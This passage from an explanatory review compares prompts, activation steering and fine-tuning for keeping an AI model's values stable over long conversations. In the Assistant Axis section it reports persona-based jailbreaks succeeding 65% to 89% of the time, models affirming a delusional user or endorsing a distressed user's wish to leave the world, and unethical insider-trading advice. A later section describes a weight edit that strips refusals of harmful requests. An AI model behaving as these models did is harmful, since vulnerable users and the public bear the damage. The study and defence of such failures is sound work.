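Even if a model drifts, it may not drift for ever. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a finite level and that reminders can lower that level. They compare a test model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which sees the original goal and the same conversation. At each turn t they measure the divergence

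D_t = Σ q_t(y) log( q_t(y) / p_t(y) )

where q_t(y) is the probability that the test model gives to the next fragment y, and p_t(y) is the reference model's probability. If the two agree exactly, D is 0. If the test model gives two possible fragments 90% and 10% while the reference gives them 50% each, D is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37.

Their model of how divergence changes from one turn to the next is

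D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

Here g is the systematic change, which depends on how large the divergence already is, η is random noise with a fixed maximum size, and δ is the effect of a reminder. To estimate g, they fit a straight line to the changes:

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b·D_t + noise

If b is negative, large divergences tend to shrink. The average change is zero at D* = −a/b, which Dongre and colleagues call the equilibrium.

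For Llama-3.1-8B without reminders, they estimated a = 29.2 and b = −1.432, so the equilibrium divergence D* is 29.2/1.432, or 20.4. If a conversation starts at a divergence of 5 and we ignore the noise, the first change is 29.2 − 1.432 × 5 = 22.0, which raises the divergence to 27.0. This is above the equilibrium, so the next change is negative, 29.2 − 1.432 × 27.0 = −9.5, and the divergence falls to 17.5. The following values are 21.6, 19.9 and 20.6. Each step overshoots the equilibrium, but the distance from it shrinks to 43% of its previous size.

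These estimates come from a task in which the model rewrites a passage for eight turns. In every turn it must use three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words, while the user asks for a more conversational style, then a personal anecdote, and so on. The test models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B. The divergence fluctuated rather than growing steadily.

The negative slope doesn't by itself show a restoring force, because random fluctuation would also produce one. If the divergence were a fresh die roll at every turn, a 6 would usually be followed by a lower number and a 1 by a higher one, so a line fitted to the changes would have a slope of about −1 with nothing pulling the numbers back. The slope was −1.05 for Llama-3.1-70B and −0.96 for GPT-4.1, so their divergence may have fluctuated around a constant level from the start. That is still evidence against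 runaway drift over eight turns, but it doesn't show that a model would recover after a hard push.

Reminders had mixed effects on the equilibrium. In the rewriting task, they lowered the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6 and for GPT-4.1 from 1.8 to 0.6, but raised it for Llama-3.1-70B from 14.8 to 15.7. That increase doesn't fit Dongre and colleagues' summary that reminders consistently shift the equilibrium downward. The 17.6 is also problematic because the fitted slope with reminders is −2.44, so each step would overshoot it by 144% of the gap. Starting from 20, the divergence would go to 14.0, 22.7 and 10.2, moving further from 17.6 each time and never settling.

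Dongre and colleagues also tested reminders in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The test models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. OpenAI's o1 rated each message from 1 to 5 on how well it fitted the customer's profile and goal.

| Model playing the customer | Divergence without reminders | With reminders | Judge's score without reminders | With reminders |
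|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and the judge's scores rose by 16% to 27%. The scores may matter more to a developer, since the models could follow their goals better and still phrase things differently from GPT-4.1. Reminders are also easy to add. The walking company could repeat its value prompt every few messages without Dev seeing it.

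Drift that levels off is reassuring only if it does so near the prompted value. Suppose the company's assistant favours the customer's judgement in 90% of test dilemmas with the value prompt and in 50% without it. If the figure falls to 85% over a long chat and stays there, the prompt keeps most of its effect. If it falls to 52%, the drift has also levelled off, but the prompt has almost no effect. The Tolkien characters played by Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct came close to the second case. A developer therefore needs to compare the level at which drift stops with the model's behaviour when it has no prompt. Dongre and colleagues' divergence can't be used for this comparison, because it measures distance from another model, and some of that distance is probably a difference in style.

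### Conversations that move a model from its default persona

Some subjects cause much more drift than others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the default persona of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the helpful assistant that post-training produces. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the model's internal activations over its replies in each role, then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the default assistant. They call the resulting direction in activation space the Assistant Axis.

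To measure how assistant-like a new reply is, they average its activations and project the average onto the axis, which gives a single number. If there were only two activations instead of thousands, the axis might be v = (0.6, 0.8). A reply with average activations (5, 5) would then score 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, and a reply with (1, 2) would score 2.2, so the second reply is less assistant-like.

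Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 playing the user. The tested model had no system prompt. All three models stayed within the assistant's usual range in conversations about coding and writing, but moved far from it when the user worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. Among individual messages, requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model close to the assistant persona, while emotional disclosures, demands that it describe its inner experience and requests to write in a particular author's voice moved it away.

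Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. They infer that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. This is some evidence against the idea that models drift by staying consistent with their earlier replies. But a distressed user usually sends several distressed messages in a row, so the latest message tends to resemble the earlier ones, and the analysis doesn't separate their effects.

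If the latest messages matter most, a model can also drift back towards its default. In one conversation, the user's first message told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker who trades on inside information. Qwen gave unethical advice at first, but after the user asked some ordinary how-to questions, its replies returned to the assistant's range and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. Dev's forty messages about trains, boots and sandwiches would probably also pull a model towards its default, as small talk did with the Tolkien characters. That would weaken a value prompt only a little if it agrees with the model's baseline bias, and more if it contradicts it, although Lu and colleagues did not test value prompts.

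In another experiment, the models answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

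Lu and colleagues then limited how far the activations could move, a method they call activation capping. While the model writes, the software changes its activations h according to

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection onto the axis and τ is the lowest projection allowed. With τ = 4, the reply that scored 7 stays as it is. The reply that scored 2.2 falls short by 1.8, so the software adds 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) to its activations, which become (2.08, 3.44) and score exactly 4.

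Lu and colleagues set τ at about the average score of a normal assistant reply, and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Prompts that use a persona to extract harmful answers had worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, and capping cut harmful responses to them by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed. They chose this setting from many by its results on those same tests, so the figures probably make capping look slightly better than it is.

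They also replayed some long conversations with the same user messages. Without the cap, Qwen told a user with growing delusions about AI that they were a pioneer of a new kind of mind, and Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With the cap, Qwen hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress. These few cases used simulated users and open models well behind the current frontier.

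OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in August 2025, writing that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. Later that year, Geng recounts, US state attorneys general warned that overly affirming chatbots could reinforce delusions in vulnerable users. Both statements concerned safety training, which a developer's prompt doesn't control, but they suggest that conversation length matters in commercial products as well as simulations.

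Capping would not keep a prompted value stable. The axis measures how much a model resembles its default assistant, and a model can switch between favouring self-direction and favouring security while staying within the assistant's range. Capping could also make it harder for a developer to give the model a persona. With the cap on, Piet might get a rescue volunteer who sounds much like the website's assistant.

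### Holding a position under pressure

*Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MANTA, a benchmark that tests whether models keep a position on animal welfare when a user pushes back. Each of its 1,088 conversations has five turns. The user first asks an everyday question that involves an animal's welfare without mentioning it, such as whether one citrus-spray bark collar is as good as another. The second message raises welfare openly and asks for the model's position. The next three put pressure on that position by appealing to other people's opinions, culture, cost or practicality, or by questioning the evidence. Every model faces the same plan of pressure.

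Luong and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Mistral Small, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 3.3 70B. A judge model gave each conversation two scores from 0 to 1. The recognition score measures whether the model brought up welfare unprompted in its first reply. The stability score measures how well the model kept its position from the second turn over the last three turns.

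Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first for both recognition and stability, and GPT-5.5 was second for stability, well ahead of the other five models. Four models ranked differently on the two scores. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was fifth for recognition and last for stability. Mistral Small was last for recognition but ranked above Gemini and Grok 4.3 for stability. Across individual conversations, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.49. A developer who tested only the first reply would therefore learn something about how a model behaves under pressure, but not enough to choose between similar models.

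Stability also depended on the animal, averaging 0.60 for companion animals, 0.52 for wild ones, 0.46 for farmed ones and 0.40 for invertebrates. Appeals to other people's opinions and to cost lowered it most, whatever the animal. Some of the gap between animals must come from the different situations they appear in, because the gap shrank to 0.03 when Luong and colleagues changed only the species in a scenario. But they swapped animals that suit the same scene, such as rabbit and fox or crayfish and shrimp, so a small gap is to be expected.

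The stability scores are not very reliable. Three experts rated 40 of Claude Opus 4.7's conversations, and their ratings agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.21. The automatic judge scored 0.27 points higher than the experts on average, partly because it treated hedged statements as firmer than the experts did. To prevent a model from favouring its own family, GPT-5.4 judged Claude Opus 4.7's conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the other models', so a difference between the judges could account for some of Claude Opus 4.7's lead.

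A more basic problem is that the stability score rewards a model for keeping its position whatever the user says, even though some of the pressure users apply consists of reasons to reconsider. If a farmer explains that a change would bankrupt the farm, a sensible adviser might soften its recommendation without caring less about the animals. MANTA would score this as a loss of stability, just as a strict test of the walking company's prompt would lower the assistant's score for responding to Dev's fainting.

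MANTA also scores only what models write. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), a benchmark for models that act on a user's behalf, argues that text answers don't show whether a model's concern for animals carries over into action when it has tools. Geng and colleagues' debates give some reason to take this objection seriously, since Claude Sonnet 4 changed what it did in 40% of cases and what it said in only 25%.

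## Does activation steering hold a value more steadily than a prompt?

Activation steering often holds a value more steadily than a prompt, but steering in some directions leaves the model just repeating itself. Both findings come from the ten-turn experiment by Liscio and colleagues, the most direct comparison of the two methods on values. Most other comparisons test single answers and behaviours other than values, and in those steering rarely does better than a well-written prompt.

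There is good reason to expect steering to last. A system prompt is only part of the text the model reads, so it may have less influence as the conversation grows. A steering vector doesn't compete with that text, because the software adds it to the model's internal activations again for every word fragment the model writes, whether it is answering Dev's first message or his fortieth. The main practical obstacle is that developers need access to those activations, which they don't have for most models they rent through a provider's interface.

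### How steering works

Liscio and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition (CAA), which uses two sets of texts that express opposed values, such as advice that backs a person's own judgement and advice that puts safety first. The researcher runs the model over every text, records its activations at one layer, averages them for each set and subtracts one average from the other. In the resulting steering vector, whatever the two sets share, such as grammar, mostly cancels out, and whatever consistently separates them remains. Liscio and colleagues drew their texts from a pool of about 67,000 already labelled for Schwartz values, while some researchers use matched pairs of texts so that more cancels out.

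While the model writes, the software changes its activations h at the chosen layer to

h′ = h + α·a

where a is the steering vector and α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes towards the opposite value.

Suppose there were only two activations. Two texts that favour self-direction give (3, 1) and (1, 1), which average (2, 1). Two that favour security give (0, 1) and (2, 2), which average (1, 1.5). The steering vector from security to self-direction is then (2, 1) − (1, 1.5) = (1, −0.5). If the model's current activations are (1, 2) and α is 4, the software adds (4, −2) and the model continues from (5, 0). To steer towards security, the software would subtract (4, −2) and the model would continue from (−3, 4).

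This push is the same size whether or not the model already leans the right way. (The cap on the Assistant Axis, by contrast, acts only when the activations fall below a limit.) Liscio and colleagues therefore also tested a soft variant, which adjusts the strength to

α′ = α·σ(−h·a)

The dot product h·a is large when the current activations already point along the steering vector. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the example, h·a = 1 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0, and σ(0) = 0.5, so the strength drops from 4 to 2. Activations of (3, 2) give a dot product of 2, and the strength falls to about 0.5. For (0, 4), which points the other way, the strength is about 3.5. The soft variant never steers more strongly than the plain one with the same α. Liscio and colleagues used one α for both, so if the soft variant does less damage, part of the reason may be its weaker steering.

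They compared these two methods with an ordinary system prompt and with prompting that added reminders only when they seemed necessary. A separate model, gpt-oss-20b, rated the assistant's latest reply from −2 to 2 for how well it fitted the target value. A negative score triggered a reminder, which was firmer for −2 than for −1.

### Ten turns with a user who pulls

The assistants were Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, all instruction-tuned. Each discussed ten decisions with a simulated user. Five decisions set self-direction against security, such as whether to leave a stable job for more independent work or whether to travel without a fixed itinerary. The other five set universalism against power, such as whether to spend a budget on one's own department or on a project for the whole organisation. Gemma 4 31B played the user for ten turns, writing every message except the first,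 which was fixed for each scenario.

Liscio and colleagues ran each scenario in seven conditions. In one, neither the user nor the assistant pushed towards a value. In two, only the user pushed, towards one value or the other. In the remaining four, the user and the assistant both pushed, either the same way or opposite ways. They ran those four with each of the four methods, which makes 3 + 4 × 4 = 19 set-ups per scenario and 3 × 10 × 19 = 570 in all. They repeated each set-up with five random seeds.

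Liscio and colleagues scored every turn with a linear probe that they had trained on the same pool of texts. For each of the ten Schwartz values, the probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, using weights learned in training. They then converted each score to the number of standard deviations it lies above its average over the training texts. The alignment at turn t, written A_t, is the score for one value minus the score for its rival. If self-direction is 2 standard deviations above its average and security is 1, A_t is 1. To keep the steering itself out of the measurement, they ran the finished reply through the model in a separate pass and scored that.

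Two numbers sum up a conversation of T turns:

average effect = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T) / T

net drift = A_T − A₁

When a prompt favoured self-direction and the user pulled towards security, Qwen3-14B's alignment started at 2.10, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn and stayed there. If it were 0.25 in each of turns 2 to 10, the average effect would be (2.10 + 9 × 0.25)/10 = 0.435, which looks like a modest success. The net drift would be 0.25 − 2.10 = −1.85, reflecting the loss of most of the effect after one reply.

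### Who wins when the pulls oppose

All three unsteered models favoured self-direction over security and, more weakly, universalism over power. When only the user pushed towards a value, the assistant tended to follow. This shifted the average to favour power over universalism, but not security over self-direction. Steering the assistant in the same direction as the user usually added little to the user's effect. Llama-3.1-70B was a partial exception, because prompts moved it further than the user did alone.

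The opposing conditions give 48 cases (three models, two trade-offs, four methods and two ways of assigning the sides). In 39 of them, the average alignment fell on the side of the model's baseline bias, whether the user or the assistant was pushing that way. The nine exceptions were spread across the methods. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's bias determines which side prevails.

It's also possible that the two pulls cancel out. Suppose a model's baseline alignment is 0.4 towards self-direction, and the user and the prompt can each move it by 0.5. If they pull in opposite directions, the result is 0.4 whichever side each is on. The model then always favours self-direction, even though the prompt moves it as much as the user does. Either way, a prompt that opposes both the user and the bias has to be clearly stronger than the user's pull to overcome them.

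This is fairly good news for the walking company, because its prompt pushes these models in the direction they already tend. A customer who kept bringing up the dangers probably wouldn't reverse the assistant's advice. A mountain-safety charity that wanted the same models to put security first would have a harder job, whether it used steering or a prompt.

### Prompts fade and steering breaks

Only part of Qwen's fall from 2.10 was due to the prompt. When the user pulled towards security, Qwen's alignment fell by 1.96 between the first and last turn with the prompt and by 1.18 without one. The prompt's lead over no prompt therefore shrank by 0.78. The same subtraction for all three models gives the following changes in lead when the assistant was steered towards self-direction against a cautious user.

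| Model | Change in the prompt's lead | Change in CAA's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −0.78 | −0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.76 | −0.13 |

Steering was steadier in two of the three models, and the steered text was about as fluent as the unsteered text. This is the walking company's situation, so steering would be a reasonable choice there. However, the subtraction shows only how much each lead changed, not how large it was. Alignment also varied a lot between scenarios.

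Steering against a model's bias is the harder test. The next table covers the conversations in which both the assistant and the user pushed towards the value the model does not favour. A positive drift means the model moved back towards its default. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored coherence from 0 to 100, based on how fluent and logical the text was.

| Model and target value | Drift, prompt | Drift, CAA | Coherence, prompt | Coherence, CAA |
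|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, power | 0.41 | −0.98 | 82.6 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, power | 1.15 | −0.13 | 92.7 | 84.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, power | 0.94 | −0.44 | 92.7 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, security | −0.09 | −0.06 | 78.5 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, security | 1.25 | −0.48 | 92.8 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, security | 0.89 | −0.14 | 92.9 | 79.3 |

The prompt's effect weakened in five of the six rows, and CAA's in none. For Llama-3.1-70B and power, steering held its direction and barely reduced fluency, which is the best result for steering in the experiment. But steering towards security badly damaged the text of the two smaller models. Qwen's coherence on this trade-off was 83.5 without steering. With steering, it fell to 25.0 when the user also pushed towards security and to 21.5 when the user pushed the other way. In the rubric, a score below 25 means gibberish, endless repetition or similar.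 Under CAA, about 70% of Qwen's sentences were near copies of sentences from earlier turns, compared with 9% without steering.

Both Llama models broke down when CAA steered them towards universalism, which they favour, and stayed mostly fluent when it steered them towards power. For Llama-3.1-8B, coherence was about 24 when steered towards universalism and 85 or more when steered towards power. The collapse therefore didn't depend on whether the steering opposed the model's bias. Liscio and colleagues don't know why model families differ in which direction fails. A developer who tested steering towards only one of two opposed values could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

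The adaptive methods helped in some cases. Reminders cut the drift of Llama-3.1-8B away from power from 1.15 to 0.18, and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 0.94 to 0.56. For security they made little difference to either model, with drifts of 1.04 and 0.92. Dongre and colleagues found similarly uneven effects when they tested reminders on fixed goals instead of values. Soft steering delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. When the steering and the user both pushed towards security, it raised Qwen's coherence from 25.0 to 46.3 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 28.5 to 74.1.

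Low drift can be a sign of broken text, because a model that repeats one sentence gets nearly the same score every turn. Liscio and colleagues also measured the average change in alignment from one turn to the next. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was only 0.13 to 0.20 in the four conditions where CAA collapsed, compared with 0.39 to 0.77 for the other methods. Some of the small drifts in the table are probably partly due to broken text, especially the two in the rows with coherence below 30.

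Repetition is also easier to notice than a fading prompt. A customer will complain about an assistant that writes the same sentence eight times, and a simple script can detect it. When a prompt's effect fades, the replies stay polite, fluent and plausible, so only a test of the value itself will show that the advice has changed.

### How far to trust the scores

The probe is moderately accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.66 between its scores and the labels in the test texts across the three models. It did much better on security (about 0.75) than on power (0.24 to 0.30), so the results for universalism against power are based on less accurate measurements. Liscio and colleagues trained the probe on separate texts but applied it to whole conversations, and they did not check its scores against human judgement. Because A_t is a difference, it can't show whether a model became more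 cautious or only placed less value on independence.

The comparison between CAA and prompts may also favour CAA, because the steering vector and the probe come from the same pool of texts and the same layer. If the texts labelled as security in that pool also tend to be formal, for example, the vector will push the model towards a formal tone and the probe will count that tone as security. Scoring the replies in a separate pass doesn't remove this problem, because the formal words are still in them. A prompt that makes a model favour security without sounding formal would score lower.

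They tested three steering strengths (α) per model and chose the smallest with a clear effect. Stronger steering did not reliably work better. When Llama-3.1-8B was steered towards security, its coherence score fell from 90.3 at α = 3 to 28.5 at 4 and 11.6 at 5, while the average effect barely changed between 4 and 5 (−0.33 and −0.35). For Llama-3.1-70B, the average effect was 0.19, −0.03 and 0.29 from the weakest steering to the strongest, so the strongest steering had an effect in the wrong direction. A finer search or a different layer might give a setting that holds the value and keeps the text coherent.

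The test also used only one simulated user, Gemma 4. A real customer might argue better or change the subject. The conversations were in English and ended after ten turns, so they cover only the first part of Dev's conversation.

### Comparisons beyond values

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested steering on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour they wrote five prompts that elicit it and five that elicit its opposite or something neutral, paired each prompt with 20 questions, and steered with the mean difference in activations at layer 15. They compared the steered answers with answers to a plain instruction to show the behaviour. GPT-4.1 scored from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer showed it.

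| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as flattery or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak explain the split by what each behaviour requires. A single direction can capture a personality trait because a trait changes how a model responds, but a vector does not supply the facts about Marie Curie's life that a model needs to play her. By this reasoning, a value such as security should steer about as well as a personality trait, while Piet should get better results for his rescue volunteer with a prompt. But Bas and Novak did not test values, and the difference on traits is only three points.

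Steered responses were also much less coherent than prompted ones (49.3 on average, against about 88) and less relevant to the question (44.0, against roughly 80). These averages cover all the trials, so if they include the strongest of the 20 strengths that Bas and Novak tried, a developer who chose the strength carefully would see less damage. As the strength rose, the trait became more visible and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. A larger gap between the two sets of activations didn't predict better steering (the correlation was −0.05), so a developer can't tell from the vector alone whether it will work. Bas and Novak also describe fine-tuning as a third method, but report scores only for steering and prompting.

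*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison. It evaluated 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. The task was to work one of 500 concepts into answers to ordinary instructions. The study also measured what else changed, including knowledge, mathematics, fluency, social bias and resistance to misuse. The prompting baseline was stronger than a one-line instruction, because another model wrote a short steering text for each concept.

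No activation steering method made a model express the concepts more strongly than this prompt did without also causing more side effects. The simple difference of averages, which CAA uses, did much worse than the prompt. On the 2-billion-parameter model, it raised the concept score by 0.31 on a scale of 0 to 2, while the prompt raised it by 0.96. The best steering method raised it by 1.31, but it lowered the score for answering the instruction by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the prompt. Steering can be adjusted over a wider range of strengths, so a developer who needs a very strong effect can use it and accept the side effects.

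Yang and colleagues also tested whether the effect survives a change of language. They measured the gain in an overall score, which combines the concept, relevance and fluency, on English instructions and then on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. On the smaller model, the prompt kept all of its gain in the other languages, while the simple steering vector kept 46%. The vector still brought the concept into the answers almost as well as in English, but its gain shrank because the answers were less fluent and less relevant to the instruction.

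Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, are more optimistic about steering. They cite evidence that it works robustly across many concepts, models and tasks, and give prompting a mixed rating for reliability because it is sensitive to phrasing. The two views are easier to reconcile if robustness means that steering usually moves the model in the intended direction. Many of the methods Yang and colleagues tested did this, and they object to steering's other effects.

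Activation steering can fail in instruction-tuned models, the kind that companies use. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) steered the base and instruction-tuned versions of four small models, Smollm3-3B and three sizes of Qwen3, towards 60 everyday concepts such as carrots. Steering worked on the base models but made their replies much less fluent. One reply kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". On the instruction-tuned versions, three steering methods, including CAA, hardly worked, and most replies looked just like unsteered ones.

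All three assistants that Liscio and colleagues tested were instruction-tuned, and they did respond to CAA. Steering strength may explain the difference, since Liscio and colleagues raised α until they saw a clear effect. It may also be easier to change the emphasis of advice on a topic the user has raised than to make a model talk about carrots when the user has asked for a story. Neither explanation has been tested yet.

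Macocco and colleagues also found that prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at adding a concept, but all three steering methods were better at removing one. They tested removal only on toxic language. A value prompt usually has to do a bit of both. For example, asking for more respect for the customer's judgement also means asking for fewer warnings.

This study's check of quality measures is useful to anyone who monitors a steered model. Perplexity, which is low when a text is easy to predict, had no correlation with fluency across the study's set-ups, because repeated sentences are easy to predict. Many studies nevertheless use it as evidence that steered text is still fluent. The share of distinct words in a reply had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency and takes almost no computation.

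### Steering towards a value chosen in advance

Liscio and colleagues cite two steering methods that can push a model towards either side of a value trade-off, ConVA (Jin and colleagues, 2025) and VALUEFLOW (Kim and colleagues, 2026), and note that the evidence for both comes mainly from single answers.

ConVA's way of setting the steering strength may affect collapse. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) adopt it in *VISPA* and explain that a probe estimates how clearly the current activations express the target value, and the software then applies the smallest push that induces the value. In the two-dimensional example, a reply already at (3, 2) might need no push, while CAA with α = 4 would still add (4, −2). An adaptive push should do less harm than a fixed one, though soft steering rests on a similar idea and only delayed the collapse. Running the calibrated version over ten turns would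 test whether it does better.

VISPA draws on 31 values, including the ten Schwartz values, six cultural dimensions and several moral theories. For each question, a small classifier picks the six most relevant values. A Llama model with 7 or 8 billion weights then writes one answer per value, steered towards that value alone, and a main model combines the answers. Zheng and colleagues chose this design because, they report, mixing steering directions in one answer makes the output unstable and dilutes each value.

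On a benchmark of health dilemmas, with LLaMA2-7B as the main model, VISPA's final answers covered 35.9% of the relevant values, compared with 23.1% for Ethos, a method that prompts a model to answer as several personas. VISPA had the highest coverage with five of the seven main models. With Qwen2.5-14B, Ethos covered more than VISPA (42.7% to 37.9%). On a general benchmark with LLaMA2-13B, the two methods had nearly equal coverage (30.3% and 30.0%).

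These figures don't isolate the effect of steering, because the two systems also differ in how they choose their perspectives. Zheng and colleagues found that choosing relevant values gave better results than choosing the same number at random, so some of VISPA's advantage may come from its choice of values. A fair comparison would use a prompt for each of the same six values. The benchmarks score answers to separate questions, so they don't show whether a steered value lasts through a conversation.

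### When the push is part of the weights

All the steering so far happens while the model writes, so the software that runs the model has to support it. A provider that releases a model for download can't count on that support, but it can build the steering into the weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether steering built in this way survives further training.

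They changed the weight matrices W that write into the model's running activations to

W′ = W + k·d·dᵀ·W

where d is a direction of length 1 for some behaviour and k is a strength. This has the same effect as changing the activations those matrices produce to h + k·d·(d·h). With d = (0.6, 0.8), k = 0.5 and h = (1, 2), the dot product is 2.2, so the edit adds 1.1 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (1.66, 2.88). A negative k weakens the behaviour instead.

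Glass and colleagues point out that this edit can't reproduce CAA, which adds the same vector whatever the activations are, because the built-in version multiplies what is already there. In a value trade-off, suppose d runs from security to self-direction and h = (−1, −2) stands for a reply that leans towards security. The edit changes h to (−1.66, −2.88), which leans further towards security. A provider could use the edit to make a model more decisive, but the edit alone wouldn't make the model favour a particular side.

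Their experiment used two behaviours that don't have this problem. They made five models with 3 to 14 billion weights answer more briefly, and in separate runs made them refuse harmful requests less often. They then trained the edited models further, either by supervised fine-tuning on a large set of question-and-answer examples or by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Neither training set was chosen to reverse the edit.

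| Average over five models | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |
| Share of harmful requests refused | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

Models can be compared by the share of the edit's effect that remained after further training. For Qwen3-14B, the edit shortened answers by 13.7 tokens, from 30.8 to 17.1, and supervised fine-tuning brought them back to 26.8. Answers were still 4.0 tokens shorter than before the edit, so 29% of the effect remained. The share was 100% for Llama-3.2-3B, whose answers stayed as short as the edit had made them, and about zero for SOLAR-10.7B, whose answers returned to about their original length. Averaged over the models, supervised fine-tuning left 73% of the effect on brevity and 31% of the effect on refusals. Reinforcement learning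 left almost all of the edit's effect.

The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the table doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally weakens an edit less. Glass and colleagues think the content of the data matters most. About 0.1% of the supervised examples were refusals, which directly rewarded the behaviour the edit had suppressed, while few examples encouraged long answers. The researchers did not vary that share, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, very little contrary data can undo a built-in edit. The walking company might build in a preference for the customer's judgement, then lose much of the effect by fine-tuning on its guides' old emails because a few of them told people to stay at home.

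Further training reversed at most 0.8% of the edit in any run, even in models whose old behaviour had fully returned. These models now produced the behaviour in another way, so a provider who checked the weights and found the edit intact would have wrongly concluded that it still worked. Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training. They also prefer steering at run time wherever the software allows it, since a developer can compute a new vector from the newly trained model.

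## Does fine-tuning hold a value more steadily than a prompt?

Fine-tuning makes a character more stable than a system prompt does, at least in small open models when users tell them to stop playing it. But fine-tuning isn't always better at getting a model to express a value in the first place. In an experiment with fifteen values, post-trained models expressed the target value in 16% to 54% of their texts when a prompt asked for it, but in only about 4% after further training without such a prompt. Differences in the training data probably explain much of this gap.

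For the walking company, fine-tuning would build the preference for the customer's judgement into the model, so there would be no instruction for Dev's forty messages to crowd out. Those messages would still influence every reply, though, so a trained value can drift too.

### Examples, pairs and adapters

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests with good answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. For a request x and an answer y, training lowers the loss

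L = −log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the answer. Raising that probability from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the loss from 4.6 to 2.3. The company might pair Ruth's question with an answer that describes the dangers of the ridge and then leaves the choice to her.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs two answers to each request, a chosen one (c) and a rejected one (r). The loss is

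L = −log σ( β log[π(c | x) / π₀(c | x)] − β log[π(r | x) / π₀(r | x)] )

Here π₀ is the model before this training, σ is the sigmoid function from soft steering, and β is a setting. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. If training makes the chosen answer 100 times as probable as before and the rejected one a hundredth as probable, the loss with β = 0.1 falls to 0.34, and further change would lower it more. With β = 0.9 the loss falls almost to zero, so further change would barely lower it. In theory, then, a low β lets the model move further from where it began.

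Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so many researchers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). They freeze each weight matrix W and add the product of two thin matrices, W + s·B·A, where s is a fixed scale and training changes only B and A. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. If B has four columns and A has four rows (rank 4), they have 32,768 weights between them. A developer can store B and A, together called an adapter, separately from the model.

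### Training a character from a written description

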